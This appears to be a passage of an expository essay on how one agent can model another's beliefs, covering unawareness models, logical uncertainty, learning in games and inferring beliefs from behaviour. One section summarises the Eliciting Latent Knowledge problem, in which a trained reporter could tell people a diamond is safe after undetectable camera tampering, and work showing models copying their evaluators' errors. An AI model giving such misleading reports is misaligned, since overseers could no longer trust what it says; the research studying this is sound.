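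An information partition can't describe this Bob. In any cell where he doesn't know that it is hailing, he knows that he doesn't know, because he knows which cell he is in. Some economists had hoped to describe agents like him by letting an agent's groups of possible states overlap. Dekel and colleagues illustrate the idea with Sherlock Holmes's Watson. If a man breaks in, the dog barks, and if a dog breaks in, the cat howls. Either noise tells Watson what has happened. On a quiet night he fails to infer that nobody broke in, so he leaves all three possibilities open. He doesn't know that there is a human intruder, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know, because he can't rule out the state in which he would know.

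That looks like unawareness. But the same model implies that Watson is aware of his own unawareness of a human intruder, which he could hardly be without thinking of a human intruder. Dekel and colleagues prove that no model of this kind can do better. They require three things of unawareness, for any event E:

- If Bob is unaware of E, he doesn't know E, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know it.
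- Bob never knows that he is unaware of E.
- If Bob is unaware of E, he is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Suppose Bob is unaware of hail. By the third condition, he is also unaware of being unaware of hail. By the first, he then doesn't know that he doesn't know he is unaware of it. But by the second, "Bob doesn't know that he is unaware of hail" is true in every state, so there is something true in every state that Bob doesn't know. This can't happen in a model built on groups of possible states, where an agent knows whatever is true throughout his group. The same argument works for any event, so Bob can't be unaware of anything.

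Giving up that feature of knowledge doesn't help much. A second theorem assumes only that if Bob is aware of something, he knows trivial truths about it, such as "if it hails, it hails". Under that assumption, if he is unaware of one thing, he is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to using each state as both Alice's and Bob's description of a way the world might be. Bob's descriptions should leave hail out, so that claims about hail are neither true nor false in them.

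Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004) model this in *Interactive Unawareness* with several linked state spaces, one for each vocabulary. With rain and hail there are four spaces, one describing both, one only rain, one only hail, and one neither. Each state in a richer space has a counterpart in every poorer one, which Alice finds by deleting the facts that the poorer vocabulary can't express. When it is raining and hailing, Bob considers two states possible, "rain" and "no rain", both in the space that describes only rain.

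The event "it hails" contains the states in which it hails, and its negation contains the states that mention hail but in which it doesn't hail. Bob's possible states belong to neither. With three facts instead of two, there are 27 states, and each fact is true in nine of them, false in nine and not mentioned in nine.

The model meets all three conditions and avoids the theorem because "it hails or it doesn't" is no longer true in every state. Bob is aware of hail exactly when he knows that it either hails or doesn't. Heifetz and colleagues use the model to explain trades that ordinary models rule out. If a firm's owner has thought of a possible lawsuit but not a possible invention, and a buyer has thought of the invention but not the lawsuit, both can be happy with a price equal to the firm's present value. Schipper surveys versions of these models with probabilities, including type spaces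 with unawareness.

Researchers disagree about whether Alice needs more than an ordinary state space to represent Bob's unawareness. Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, object that Dekel and colleagues impose their conditions even in states that only represent what Bob can't rule out. An unaware Bob doesn't know that he doesn't know he is unaware. The usual way to represent this is to include a state in which he does know he is unaware, although no real Bob could be in that state. If the conditions need to hold only in states that represent real situations, an ordinary state space can contain an unaware Bob. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, also defends ordinary state spaces, by revising the rule that an agent knows whatever is true in every state.

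Fritz and Lederman also point out that an ordinary state space treats "it rains" and "it rains, and it either hails or doesn't" as one event, because they are true in the same states. If awareness of a combined statement requires awareness of its parts, then anyone aware of rain is also aware of hail and, by the same reasoning, of everything else. They argue that the requirement fails for some kinds of awareness. Inspector Gregory, in the Holmes story, had the concept of a dog doing nothing in the night but hadn't attended to it. Bob's case is harder because he lacks the concept of hail altogether.

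If Alice only wants a variable for Bob's belief about hail, she can give it an extra value, "none", for outcomes in which he has never heard of hail. She then has to be careful when conditioning, because "Bob's credence in hail isn't above one half" could describe someone who doubts that it will hail or someone who has never thought about it. The linked spaces become more useful when agents have beliefs about one another's awareness.

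### Translating from another ontology

The linked spaces work because Alice has the larger vocabulary and can shrink it to get Bob's. She can't do this if Bob is a meteorologist who sorts rainy days into types she has never heard of. She can still include his credence in rain as a variable and learn how often it rains when that credence is 0.8. She will have more trouble finding out what he believes about something for which he has no single concept.

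*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), poses this problem for a machine. In its example, a computer guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and chooses a series whose video would look good to people. Some videos look good only because a thief has tampered with the camera. A computer that predicts such a video must somehow represent the tampering, but people can't see it by watching the video. They would like to train an extra part of the computer's model, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

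For simplicity, Christiano and colleagues assume that the people and the machine reason with different Bayesian networks. The human network has a node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "inside a robber's pack". The machine's network may have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. An honest reporter, which they call the direct translator, searches these points for the diamond and picks the matching value in the human network. Another possible reporter, the human simulator, uses only the predicted video to work out what a person would conclude from watching it.

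The two reporters give the same answers whenever people can tell what is going on, and people can supply reliable training examples only for those cases. When the tampering is too good for anyone to notice, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. If Alice questions the human simulator, she learns only what she would have believed after watching the video herself.

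Penalising complicated reporters during training is one way to try to favour the translator, but it could favour the simulator if the machine is large enough. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, but that model stays the same size as the machine's network grows, while translation can get more complicated.

Another proposal is to penalise reporters that rely on results the machine calculates late, because the simulator needs the predicted video, which comes last. A bad reporter can get around this by answering "yes" as soon as it finds either that the diamond is safe or that people will think it is. If a thief tampers with the camera first and decides later whether to steal, the machine may calculate what people will think before it calculates what happens to the diamond.

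Christiano and colleagues call the task of matching the two networks ontology identification. They worry less about a machine that thinks in atoms where people think in solid objects than about one whose concepts have no tidy relation to people's. In 2021 they hoped to make significant progress within a year towards a solution, or at least towards a clear sense of why the problem is hard.

The problem is still open five years later. The Alignment Research Center's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, aims to distinguish predictions in which the diamond actually stays in the vault from those in which it only appears to. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 essay by the organisation's returning executive director, describes a broader plan to explain mechanically why neural networks behave as they do. The director estimates a chance of about 10% of achieving the most ambitious goals before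 AI makes the researchers' own work obsolete.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general version of the difficulty. They define an honest answer as the value the agent considers most probable, given what it observes. In one example, a machine reads weather measurements and answers questions about sunshine, which its developers can't observe. The developers can reward only answers that their own evaluation counts as correct.

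If that evaluation makes mistakes that the machine can learn to predict, every machine that does as well as possible in training will copy the evaluation instead of answering honestly. If the evaluation makes mistakes only outside training, a training method that doesn't favor any of several equally capable machines may still produce one that copies it. The theorem doesn't cover methods that choose between machines by looking inside them. Friedl and colleagues also set aside the mismatch of concepts by assuming that the machine and the developers use the same variables, but they ask what an honest answer would be when a question is about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the machine's model.

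Other work looks for training methods that might work in practice. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes varying the quality of a language model's evaluator during training and telling the model how good the evaluator is. After training, users would ask the model for answers that an ideal evaluator would approve. This relies on the model generalizing to an evaluator better than any in its training.

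Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when translation is certain to be possible. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observables but may explain them with different hidden variables. In each agent's model, the observables must be independent once the hidden variable is known. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure Bob's hidden variable determines hers, whichever one he uses, exactly when each observable on its own determines hers.

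The two forecasts in the type space example show why Alice needs this. Suppose nobody ever sees the weather. In Alice's model, the forecasts tend to agree because both depend on whether it rains, and they are independent given rain or no rain. But one forecast doesn't determine whether it rains, since it is wrong one time in five. Bob could instead use the first forecast as his hidden variable. After a "wet" first forecast, he would expect the second to be "wet" with probability 0.58, as Alice does, but nothing in his model would correspond to rain.

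If each of them read a hundred independent forecasts instead, either set would reveal the weather almost with certainty. Any variable that Bob used to explain the agreement between the two sets would then almost determine whether it rained. The theorem allows for such approximations. Similarly, one can find the temperature of a gas from either of two distant samples. But many pairs of observables have no hidden variable like this, and the theorem gives no guarantee when Alice and Bob make different predictions.

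### Unfinished calculations

Bob may share all of Alice's concepts and still not have worked out what follows from his evidence. In a 1967 article, Savage noted an absurd consequence of his own theory. A person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi would have to calculate the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the calculation cost more than the bet was worth.

The probability axioms require an agent to be certain of a calculation's result even before doing the calculation. Suppose the result is a digit. If the digit is 7, it is 7 in every possible outcome, so "the digit is 7" has probability 1. If it isn't 7, the probability is 0. The axioms therefore rule out a credence of 0.1, although a sensible person would have that credence before doing the calculation.

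Ian Hacking replied in the same year that the theory should depend on what is possible as far as the person knows. On his view, someone can know the premises of an argument without knowing its conclusion. Until Bob does the calculation, all ten digits are possible for him, and he may give each a credence of 0.1. He then learns something from the calculation, much as he would from an observation. The drawback is that logic constrains Bob's credences only as far as he has worked it out, so the theory allows someone who has worked out very little to believe almost anything.

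Alice can still define a belief variable for Bob in such cases, but she can't always calculate it by conditioning on his evidence. For example, Bob might receive pressure readings from which the forecast follows by a long calculation, and the readings mean nothing to him until he finishes it. By the definition of knowledge used earlier, he already knows the forecast. If Alice put the readings in his observation set, Milch and Koller's algorithm would make his credence in rain 0.63 or 0.10 as soon as he received them. She should instead put in the result of the calculation, with the value "unknown" if he hasn't finished. If he finishes by noon half the time, his belief variable is the same as in the earlier example where he looked at the forecast on half of all days.

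In the meantime, his credences are inconsistent. On a day when the readings imply "wet", he would still pay up to 62p for a ticket that pays £1 if the forecast is "dry". Alice could profit by selling him one, but only if she had done the calculation herself.

A calculation can also change Bob's credence before he finishes it. Suppose he wants to know whether a randomly chosen number of about a hundred digits is prime. About 1 in 230 numbers of that size are prime. His credence should rise to about 1 in 115 when he sees that the number is odd, to 1 in 77 when he finds that 3 doesn't divide it, and to 1 in 61 when he has also ruled out 5. Milch and Koller label a belief with a stage of observation, and in this case Alice also needs to label it with a stage of calculation.

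She doesn't need to know the answer. If neither of them has calculated the digit of pi, she can include ten outcomes in her model, one for each digit, although nine of them are logically impossible. If she instead assigns probability 0.5 to Bob having finished the calculation, then in her model his credence that the digit is 7 is 0.1 with probability 0.5, 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 with probability 0.45. She can treat his result like a forecast that is always right.

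This solves the problem for only one question, and a general theory has to give credences to all mathematical statements at once. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described an algorithm that does this, called a logical inductor. It revises its credences as it calculates, and no efficient strategy for betting at the odds they set can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. For digits of pi that are too hard to compute in time, its credence in each possible value approaches 0.1 if the digits have no pattern that an efficient program could find.

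### Modelling an equal

Bob may also reason about Alice's reasoning. Say that every Saturday they each go to the park or the cinema. Alice gets a point if they go to the same place, and Bob gets one if they don't. She lists the strategies he might follow, each of which gives the probability of his next choice after any history. She assigns each strategy a prior probability, which she updates every week.

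Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that a player will learn to predict her opponent if her prior gives his actual strategy a positive probability, however small. This condition is called a grain of truth. If both players satisfy it and each responds optimally to their own predictions, their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could gain by changing strategy alone.

A grain is enough to stop Alice from predicting badly forever. If she gives Bob's actual strategy a prior of 0.001, her probability for any whole history is at least a thousandth of its probability under that strategy. Each week in which her predictions are clearly worse than the strategy's tends to increase the ratio of the strategy's probability to hers, but that ratio can never exceed a thousand.

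Giving both players a grain of truth is surprisingly hard. Suppose each thinks the other goes to the park with some fixed probability and tries to learn that probability from the record. Each player's choices then depend on the record, so neither goes with a fixed probability, and neither's actual strategy is among those the other considers.

A longer list doesn't solve the problem if Alice always goes where she thinks Bob is more likely to be, breaking ties by a fixed rule. If Bob can repeat her reasoning, he will work out where she is going and go to the other place. She never gives his actual choice a probability above one half, because if she did, she would go there too. She therefore never learns to predict him, so her prior must have given his strategy probability zero.

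In 1997, John Nachbar proved a much more general result about players who can learn to predict a varied set of strategies. Roughly, a set is varied if, along with each strategy, it contains simple variants such as the one that swaps the two actions. In a wide class of repeated games, such players can't all have best responses that their opponents can learn to predict.

In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that in some games, fully rational players who are unsure of each other's payoffs can't learn to predict each other by any method. Alice acts on her prediction, Bob sees what she does, and this may change what he does next. As a result, her probabilities for his actions are substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time.

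Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015, avoid the contradiction by sometimes answering at random. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that a program can ask whether some program, possibly the one asking, outputs 1 with a probability above *p*. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly *p*.

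A program can query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability *q*, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *q*. If 1 − *q* were above one half, the oracle would have to answer yes for certain, making 1 − *q* equal to 0. If 1 − *q* were below one half, the oracle would have to answer no for certain, making 1 − *q* equal to 1. Both cases are contradictory, so *q* must be ½, where the rules allow the oracle to answer at random. The same kind of fixed-point argument that proves Nash equilibria exist shows that some oracle answers consistently about all programs at once.

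Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein used this in 2016 to construct a set of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the set. Alice and Bob can therefore each have a grain of truth about the other. However, they have to share an oracle that a program can approximate but not compute exactly.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, extend this approach to agents that predict their own actions as well as everything else. Such an agent has a prior over whole universes, each containing itself and the other agents, and gives simpler universes more weight. With reflective oracles, these agents have a grain of truth while considering every computable universe. Meulemans and colleagues claim that the agents can predict one another consistently and so reach "infinite-order theory of mind".

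Because the agent is part of what it predicts, its own choice is evidence about what similar agents will do. For example, suppose Alice and Bob each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Alice thinks Bob will make the same choice as she does with probability *s*, whichever choice she makes. She then expects 2*s* from cooperating and 3 − 2*s* from defecting, so she expects more from cooperating if *s* is above 0.75.

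Many decision theorists would object that her choice doesn't cause his, and that whatever he does, she gets 1 more by defecting. Meulemans and colleagues side with evidential decision theory, which recommends the act she would be most pleased to learn she had chosen. They also define new equilibria for such agents and prove that agents with a grain of truth approach one version of them. But a real Alice has no oracle and can't consider every computable universe, so she still has to decide which possible Bobs to leave out of her model.

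### Predicting success but not moves

If Bob is much better than Alice at a task, she may be able to predict the result but not how he will achieve it. Some writers call this Vingean agency, after the science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write convincingly about characters far more intelligent than himself.

A chess position has 20 legal moves, and exactly one wins. Alice can't tell which, so she gives each a probability of 0.05 of being the winning move. Bob is a grandmaster who finds the winning move in 95% of such positions. Alice can't predict his move either, so she gives each move a probability of 0.05 of being the one he plays. Yet she is 95% sure that he will play the winning move, whichever it is. If he moves his rook, her credence that this move wins goes from 0.05 to 0.95. If he had chosen by rolling a die, it would have stayed at 0.05.

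Bob has no information here that Alice lacks. The rules and the position determine which move wins, just as the definition of pi determines its digits. If Alice finished the calculation, she would know the winning move and could predict that Bob would probably play it, rather than predicting only that he would succeed.

To predict Bob's success, Alice has to attribute a goal to him. If he is letting his daughter win, he will play any move but the best one. Alice can also attribute some beliefs to him. For each move, she has a variable for his credence that it wins, and she thinks one of these 20 credences is probably high, but doesn't know which. She can't tell from her model why he prefers that move. He might explain that the position is a zugzwang, a word she has never heard. She could then add the event "Bob calls it a zugzwang" to her model and learn how often he wins after saying so,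 without being able to recognise a zugzwang herself.

An agent modelling a chess expert gains little from listing his beliefs about chess separately. If she thinks he knows everything she does about the position and is almost never wrong, her probability that he believes a claim about it is close to her probability for the claim itself. Tracking his beliefs separately becomes useful when she thinks he may be mistaken or uninformed. For example, if she has seen today's forecast and he hasn't, she needs a separate variable for his credence in rain.

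## Why a model of belief needs a link to behaviour

Alice now has a variable for Bob's credence in rain, which she can calculate from his prior, his evidence and how he revises his beliefs. But if she is wrong about any of these, she can't discover the mistake, because her model doesn't include anything Bob does as a result of his credence.

### A belief that affects nothing

Let *w* stand for everything in Alice's model outside Bob's mind: the weather, the forecast and whether he looked at it. Let *b* be his credence in rain, and *o* anything Alice might observe, which may include parts of *w*. Her model then has three ingredients:

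- P(*w*), the probability of each state of the world
- P(*b* given *w*), the probability of each credence in that state, which is her account of how Bob forms beliefs
- P(*o* given *w* and *b*), the probability of each observation.

To find the probability of an observation, she multiplies the three together and adds up the results for all states and credences:

P(*o*) = Σ_w Σ_b P(*w*) × P(*b* given *w*) × P(*o* given *w* and *b*)

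Now assume that, given the state of the world, no observation depends on Bob's credence. The last factor is then P(*o* given *w*), which is the same for every *b*, so she can move it out of the inner sum:

P(*o*) = Σ_w P(*w*) × P(*o* given *w*) × Σ_b P(*b* given *w*)

The inner sum equals 1 because the belief variable must have some value. Only P(*w*) and P(*o* given *w*) remain, so she could replace her account of how Bob forms beliefs with any other, and every observation would keep the same probability.

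For example, Alice might consider three accounts of Bob. In the first, he conditions as she would, so his credence is 0.63 after "wet", 0.30 if he sees nothing and 0.10 after "dry". In the second, he ignores his prior whenever he sees a forecast, so his credences are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, in the same order. In the third, he has confused the icons in his app, so they are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.63. Alice gives each account a probability of one third, then spends a thousand days recording the weather, the forecast and whether Bob looks at it. Evidence changes the odds between two accounts only if they give it different probabilities. All three accounts give her records the same probability, so each account still has a probability of one third.

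She learns something about Bob's credence when she sees him read "wet". If he looks on half of all days, her average estimate of his credence rises from 0.34 to 0.51. But the rise comes entirely from the three updating rules she assumed and the weights she gave them, and nothing she sees later can show that it was a mistake. If she thinks statisticians rarely ignore their priors, finding out that Bob is a statistician would change the weights, but she couldn't test that assumption this way either.

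The condition in the derivation needs care when *w* completely determines Bob's credence, as it does if he always conditions. Even if Bob takes an umbrella because of his credence, one could then describe his choice as depending on *w* alone. Alice can test for a real link by changing her account of how Bob forms beliefs and leaving the rest of the model as it was. If his choice depends on his credence, the probability that he takes the umbrella can change. Without such a link, his credence is measurable in the mathematician's sense but not identifiable.

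### Adding a response rule

A response rule links belief to behaviour by giving the probability of each observable act for each credence Bob might have. A simple rule is that he takes an umbrella exactly when his credence in rain is above some threshold. The table applies two such rules to the Bob who shares Alice's prior and looks at the forecast on half of days.

| What Bob saw | Probability | Bob's credence | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.2 |
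|---|---|---|---|---|
| "wet" | 0.19 | 0.63 | umbrella | umbrella |
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.30 | no umbrella | umbrella |
| "dry" | 0.31 | 0.10 | no umbrella | no umbrella |

If Bob's threshold is 0.4, he takes an umbrella only when he has seen "wet", so seeing him with one should raise Alice's credence in rain from 0.3 to 0.63. If his threshold is 0.2, he also takes one when he has seen nothing. He then has an umbrella on 0.69 of all days, and he has one while it rains on 0.12 + 0.15 = 0.27 of all days, so her credence should rise only to 0.27 / 0.69 = 0.39. If she sees him without an umbrella, her credence should fall to 0.22 with the first threshold and 0.10 with the second.

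Alice can now check part of her model by watching Bob. The first Bob carries an umbrella on 19% of days and the second on 69%, so after a few weeks she should be able to tell which one is her neighbour.

The rule can also be probabilistic. For example, Bob might take an umbrella on 90% of the days when his credence is above 0.4, and on 20% of the others because he likes the shade. Seeing him with an umbrella would then raise her credence in rain to 0.144 / 0.333 = 0.43. If the two percentages were equal, say because he always carried an umbrella, her credence would stay at 0.3.

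### Different beliefs, same umbrella

Alice could tell the two thresholds apart only because she assumed she knew Bob's prior. We can compare the earlier Bob, who has a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.2, with a Bob who has a prior of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.4.

| What Bob saw | Prior 0.3, threshold 0.2 | Prior 0.5, threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| "wet" | 0.63, umbrella | 0.80, umbrella |
| Nothing | 0.30, umbrella | 0.50, umbrella |
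| "dry" | 0.10, no umbrella | 0.20, no umbrella |

The two Bobs have different credences in every row, but they always act the same way. Any record Alice keeps of the weather, the forecasts and the umbrellas is equally probable for both, even if she also knows when Bob looked, so she can't use it to tell them apart.

The two Bobs might act differently under a different forecast. Suppose the forecast's accuracy falls to 61%, and both Bobs know this. After "dry", the first Bob's credence in rain drops only to 0.215, still above his threshold, so he takes his umbrella. The second Bob's credence drops to 0.39, just below his threshold, so he leaves his at home.

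But a third Bob, with a prior of 0.5 and a threshold of 7/19, or about 0.37, would act just like the first after any forecast. As before, a forecast multiplies everybody's odds on rain by the same factor. The first Bob starts from odds of 3:7 and takes an umbrella when they exceed 1:4, so he takes one whenever the forecast multiplies his odds by more than 7/12. The third starts from 1:1, and his threshold corresponds to odds of 7:12, so he needs exactly the same factor. We can therefore learn from Bob's use of umbrellas how much evidence he needs before he acts, but not whether he needs so little because he already expected rain or because he hates getting wet.

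Another choice that depends on the same credence, such as a bet, might distinguish these two, but bets are harder to interpret if money is worth more to Bob on a wet day.

Alice learns something from the umbrellas alone. If Bob's evidence affects what he does only through his credence, and he acts differently after "wet" than after "dry", then his credence must differ too. She can't tell which credence is higher unless she assumes that he takes umbrellas when he thinks rain is likely.

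### Deriving the rule from what Bob wants

So far Alice has made up Bob's threshold. Milch and Koller instead derive the response rule from what the agent wants, assuming he chooses rationally. The usual alternative is for a human expert to write down how likely the agent is to take each action in each situation, which is hard in a complicated model.

An influence diagram can represent Bob's decision about the umbrella. It is a Bayesian network with two more kinds of node. A decision node stands for something the agent controls, and its parents are the variables whose values he knows when he decides. A utility node gives a number for how good the result is for him. In Bob's diagram, the parents of the umbrella decision record whether he looked at the forecast and what he saw, and the parents of the utility node are the rain and the umbrella decision.

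Suppose Bob loses 1 unit of utility by carrying an umbrella and 5 by getting wet. If his credence in rain is *p*, he expects to lose 5*p* without an umbrella and 1 with it, so he should take it when *p* is above 0.2. His expected loss without it is 0.48 after seeing "dry", 1.5 after seeing nothing and 3.2 after seeing "wet", so he should leave it at home only after "dry". If he loses only 2.5 by getting wet, his threshold is 0.4, and he should also leave it at home when he has seen nothing.

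Solving the diagram means finding the best act for every combination of things the agent might know when he decides. If there are several decisions, the standard algorithms start with the last one and work backwards, assuming that he will choose rationally each time. Milch and Koller then remove the utility nodes and turn each decision node into an ordinary one, whose table gives the best act a probability of 1. Bob's table links what he has seen to what he does, and his credence is a step in calculating it.

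The result is an ordinary Bayesian network, which Alice can use to reason backwards from acts. The United States reasoned this way in the international-crisis scenario, when a fire led it to doubt its vaccine.

This method assumes that the agent's utilities are common knowledge. Milch and Koller relax this assumption by adding preference nodes, which the agent can see and others can't. In the crisis example, one such node represents how much Iraq dislikes dealing with criminal arms traders. Alice could add one for whether Bob loses 5 or 2.5 units of utility by getting wet. If she gives each value a probability of 0.5, seeing him with an umbrella once raises her credence in rain to 0.44 and her credence that he loses 5 to 0.78.

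She can infer this about his preferences only because Milch and Koller assume a common prior, which fixes Bob's probability of rain at 0.3. If it might also be 0.5, she couldn't tell whether Bob minds getting wet a lot, or minds less but thinks rain is more likely. They also restrict the method to a single decision-maker. When several agents' choices affect one another, they would need game theory, which doesn't always give a unique answer.

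### If Bob may be irrational

People don't always choose what is best for them, even by their own standards. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what one can infer about a person's preferences without assuming that the person is rational. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives the value to the person of each act in each situation. The planner, which includes the person's biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs, turns the reward function into a policy that specifies what the person does in every situation. They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so further observation can't help.

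Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The proof chooses a planner that produces the same policy whatever reward function it receives. For example, Bob may carry an umbrella even though he wants to get soaked, because his planner makes him carry one whatever he wants.

That planner looks like a cheat, and one might expect a preference for simple explanations to exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Consider four explanations of Bob's habits:

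- He wants to stay dry and plans fairly sensibly, with a few human biases.
- He wants nothing, and his planner produces his habits regardless.
- All he wants is to do exactly what he does, and he always picks the act with the highest immediate reward.
- He wants to get wet, but his planner does the opposite of what a fairly sensible planner would do.

The second and third explanations are almost as simple as the simplest one, whatever that is, because they need be at most slightly longer in code. A few extra lines apply the simplest explanation's planner to its reward function to get Bob's policy, and a few more turn that policy into the second or third explanation. The first and fourth explanations are about equally simple, because putting one minus sign in front of the reward function and another inside the planner turns the first into the fourth. Adding the neighbours wouldn't help, because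 one could treat everybody's habits as one long policy and repeat the argument.

This argument assumes a programming language in which these steps are short. Someone could design a language that shortens the first explanation to a single symbol and makes all the others very long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. The freedom to choose a language doesn't help Alice much, because she would have to know the right explanation already to design a language that favours it.

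They also conjecture that any explanation people would find sensible is more complicated than the degenerate ones. Their evidence includes an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a complete description of a human planner would have to include many such details. Even if the conjecture is false, we can't use simplicity to choose between the first explanation and the fourth.

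Bob's credences are part of his planner here, so they are no easier to infer than his wishes. A Bob who confuses the "wet" and "dry" icons and takes an umbrella only when his credence in rain is below 0.4 behaves exactly like the Bob with a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.2.

More observations can resolve some better-known ambiguities about preferences. For instance, if an agent always acts optimally, watching him in many different environments can narrow down his reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this needn't work for an agent who may be irrational. That is also a serious problem for anyone who wants to act on such an agent's behalf. Whatever the helper does, some reward function fits the agent's behaviour and makes the helper's shortfall from the best result at least half the worst possible shortfall.

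In everyday life, people often agree about what somebody wants and when he is being foolish. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation, called normative assumptions. A modest example would be that Bob's choices usually bring him closer to what he wants. This would rule out the fourth explanation but not the third, in which he gets exactly what he wants every time.

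### A rational Bob with unknown beliefs and goals

Rationality alone wouldn't be enough for Alice either if she also had to work out what sort of world Bob thinks he lives in. The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. People can take this stance towards a chess player or a thermostat. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) presents a mathematical framework inspired by this idea, and its companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, contains the proofs.

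This approach describes a system only by its inputs and outputs. At each step, the system produces an output, possibly at random, and receives an input, which may change its later behaviour. An observer, called the theorist, knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs. To interpret it as an agent, the theorist imagines an environment for it to act in, along with a "success" event that can happen at any step. The interpretation is permissible if no other behaviour would be more likely to achieve success at least once. The imagined environment represents what the system "believes", so it needn't resemble the real one, and the success event represents what the system wants.

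Every system has at least one permissible interpretation, though it may be trivial. In what McGregor and colleagues call the doom environment, every behaviour has zero chance of success, so every behaviour, including that of a stone, is optimal.

An interpretation that fits every possible behaviour can't be used to predict what a system will do. A more useful interpretation has only one optimal behaviour, so a theorist can work out exactly what the system does from its beliefs and goal. McGregor and colleagues prove that a system has such an interpretation if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that it never chooses at random.

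For any deterministic system, we can build an environment in which only that system's behaviour is certain to succeed eventually. For Bob's umbrella habit, the environment gives him a random input each day, such as a "wet" forecast, and a 3/4 chance of success. This continues until he departs from the habit, when he enters the doom environment, where he can never succeed. If he keeps to the habit, he is certain to succeed eventually. If he follows any other habit, there is some chance that he departs from this one before his first success and so never succeeds. If he departed on the first day, for instance, he would fail with probability 1/4.

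The proof that random systems have no such interpretation relies on averages. If Bob tosses a coin to decide whether to take his umbrella, his chance of success is the average of his chances with and without it. An average can't be higher than both numbers, so at least one of the fixed choices does at least as well as tossing the coin. Tossing the coin therefore can't be the only optimal behaviour.

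This argument can fail when the agent has limited memory. In a classic puzzle, an absent-minded driver wants to leave a motorway at the second exit, but all the exits look alike and he can't remember whether he has passed any. If he always turns off, he leaves at the first exit, and if he never does, he stays on the motorway. If he continues with probability *p* at each exit, his chance of success is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is one half, so his only optimal strategy is to toss a fair coin at every exit.

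An agent's beliefs should change sensibly with the evidence. McGregor and colleagues prove that a permissible interpretation can always change in this way, at least when the agent has no limits on its memory or computation, so in that case following the system over time does not expose a silly interpretation. The theorist conditions the imagined environment on what the system has done and received, and also on its not having succeeded yet, even if it has. The resulting interpretation is permissible at the next step.

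They illustrate this with an agent that needs only one success and might get it at the first step. If it succeeds, with a probability of, say, 0.9, it enters an environment where only act A leads to another success. If it fails, it enters one where only act B leads to success. The agent can't tell which environment it is in. It should choose B, because in the first environment it has already achieved its goal. An observer could say that the agent is certain of being in the second environment, or that it gives that environment a probability of only 0.1 and knows that another success would be worthless. Both accounts predict the same behaviour, although they assign the agent very different credences.

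McGregor and colleagues don't think all permissible interpretations are equally good, and they doubt that the one built around Bob's habit would ever help explain a real agent. But their framework can't rank interpretations, whereas Dennett held that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. They suspect that the solution to ranking interpretations lies in agents' limited abilities. The framework also can't represent someone who believes there are seven biscuits in a jar but doesn't believe that the square of the number of biscuits is 49.

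Ordinary explanations avoid most of these possibilities by assuming either what the agent wants or what it believes. If Alice assumes that Bob wants to stay dry, she can learn about his beliefs from whether he carries an umbrella. If she assumes instead that he believes the forecast, she can learn how much he minds getting wet. McGregor and colleagues argue that, in general, one can't infer preferences from choices without knowing the beliefs, or beliefs without knowing the preferences.

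### What play in games can reveal

Alice could also arrange a game for Bob and Carol, with payoffs that make their best actions depend on what they believe, including what they believe about each other's beliefs. Ely and Pęski's *Hierarchies of belief and interim rationalizability* (2006) studies how a player's type affects which actions are rationalizable.

Two types with different belief hierarchies can be called strategically distinguishable, because different actions are always rationalizable for them in some game. Ely and Pęski suggest games in which players announce their own hierarchies and bet on each other's announcements. Two different hierarchies must differ at some order, and some bet on that difference will separate the types.

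Types with the same hierarchy can also play differently, which is more surprising. Ely and Pęski's example can be described as a card game. Bob and Carol each receive a card and see only their own. Each card is equally likely to be red or black, whatever the other person has. Each player then chooses left, chooses right or stays out. They each win 1 if they choose the same side when their cards match, or opposite sides when their cards differ. Anyone who chooses a side and doesn't win loses 10, and staying out is worth 0.

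Bob and Carol each have credence 0.5 that the cards match, whichever card they hold. This is common knowledge, so every type has the same hierarchy of beliefs about whether the cards match. Yet Bob and Carol can win every time if each goes left with a red card and right with a black one.

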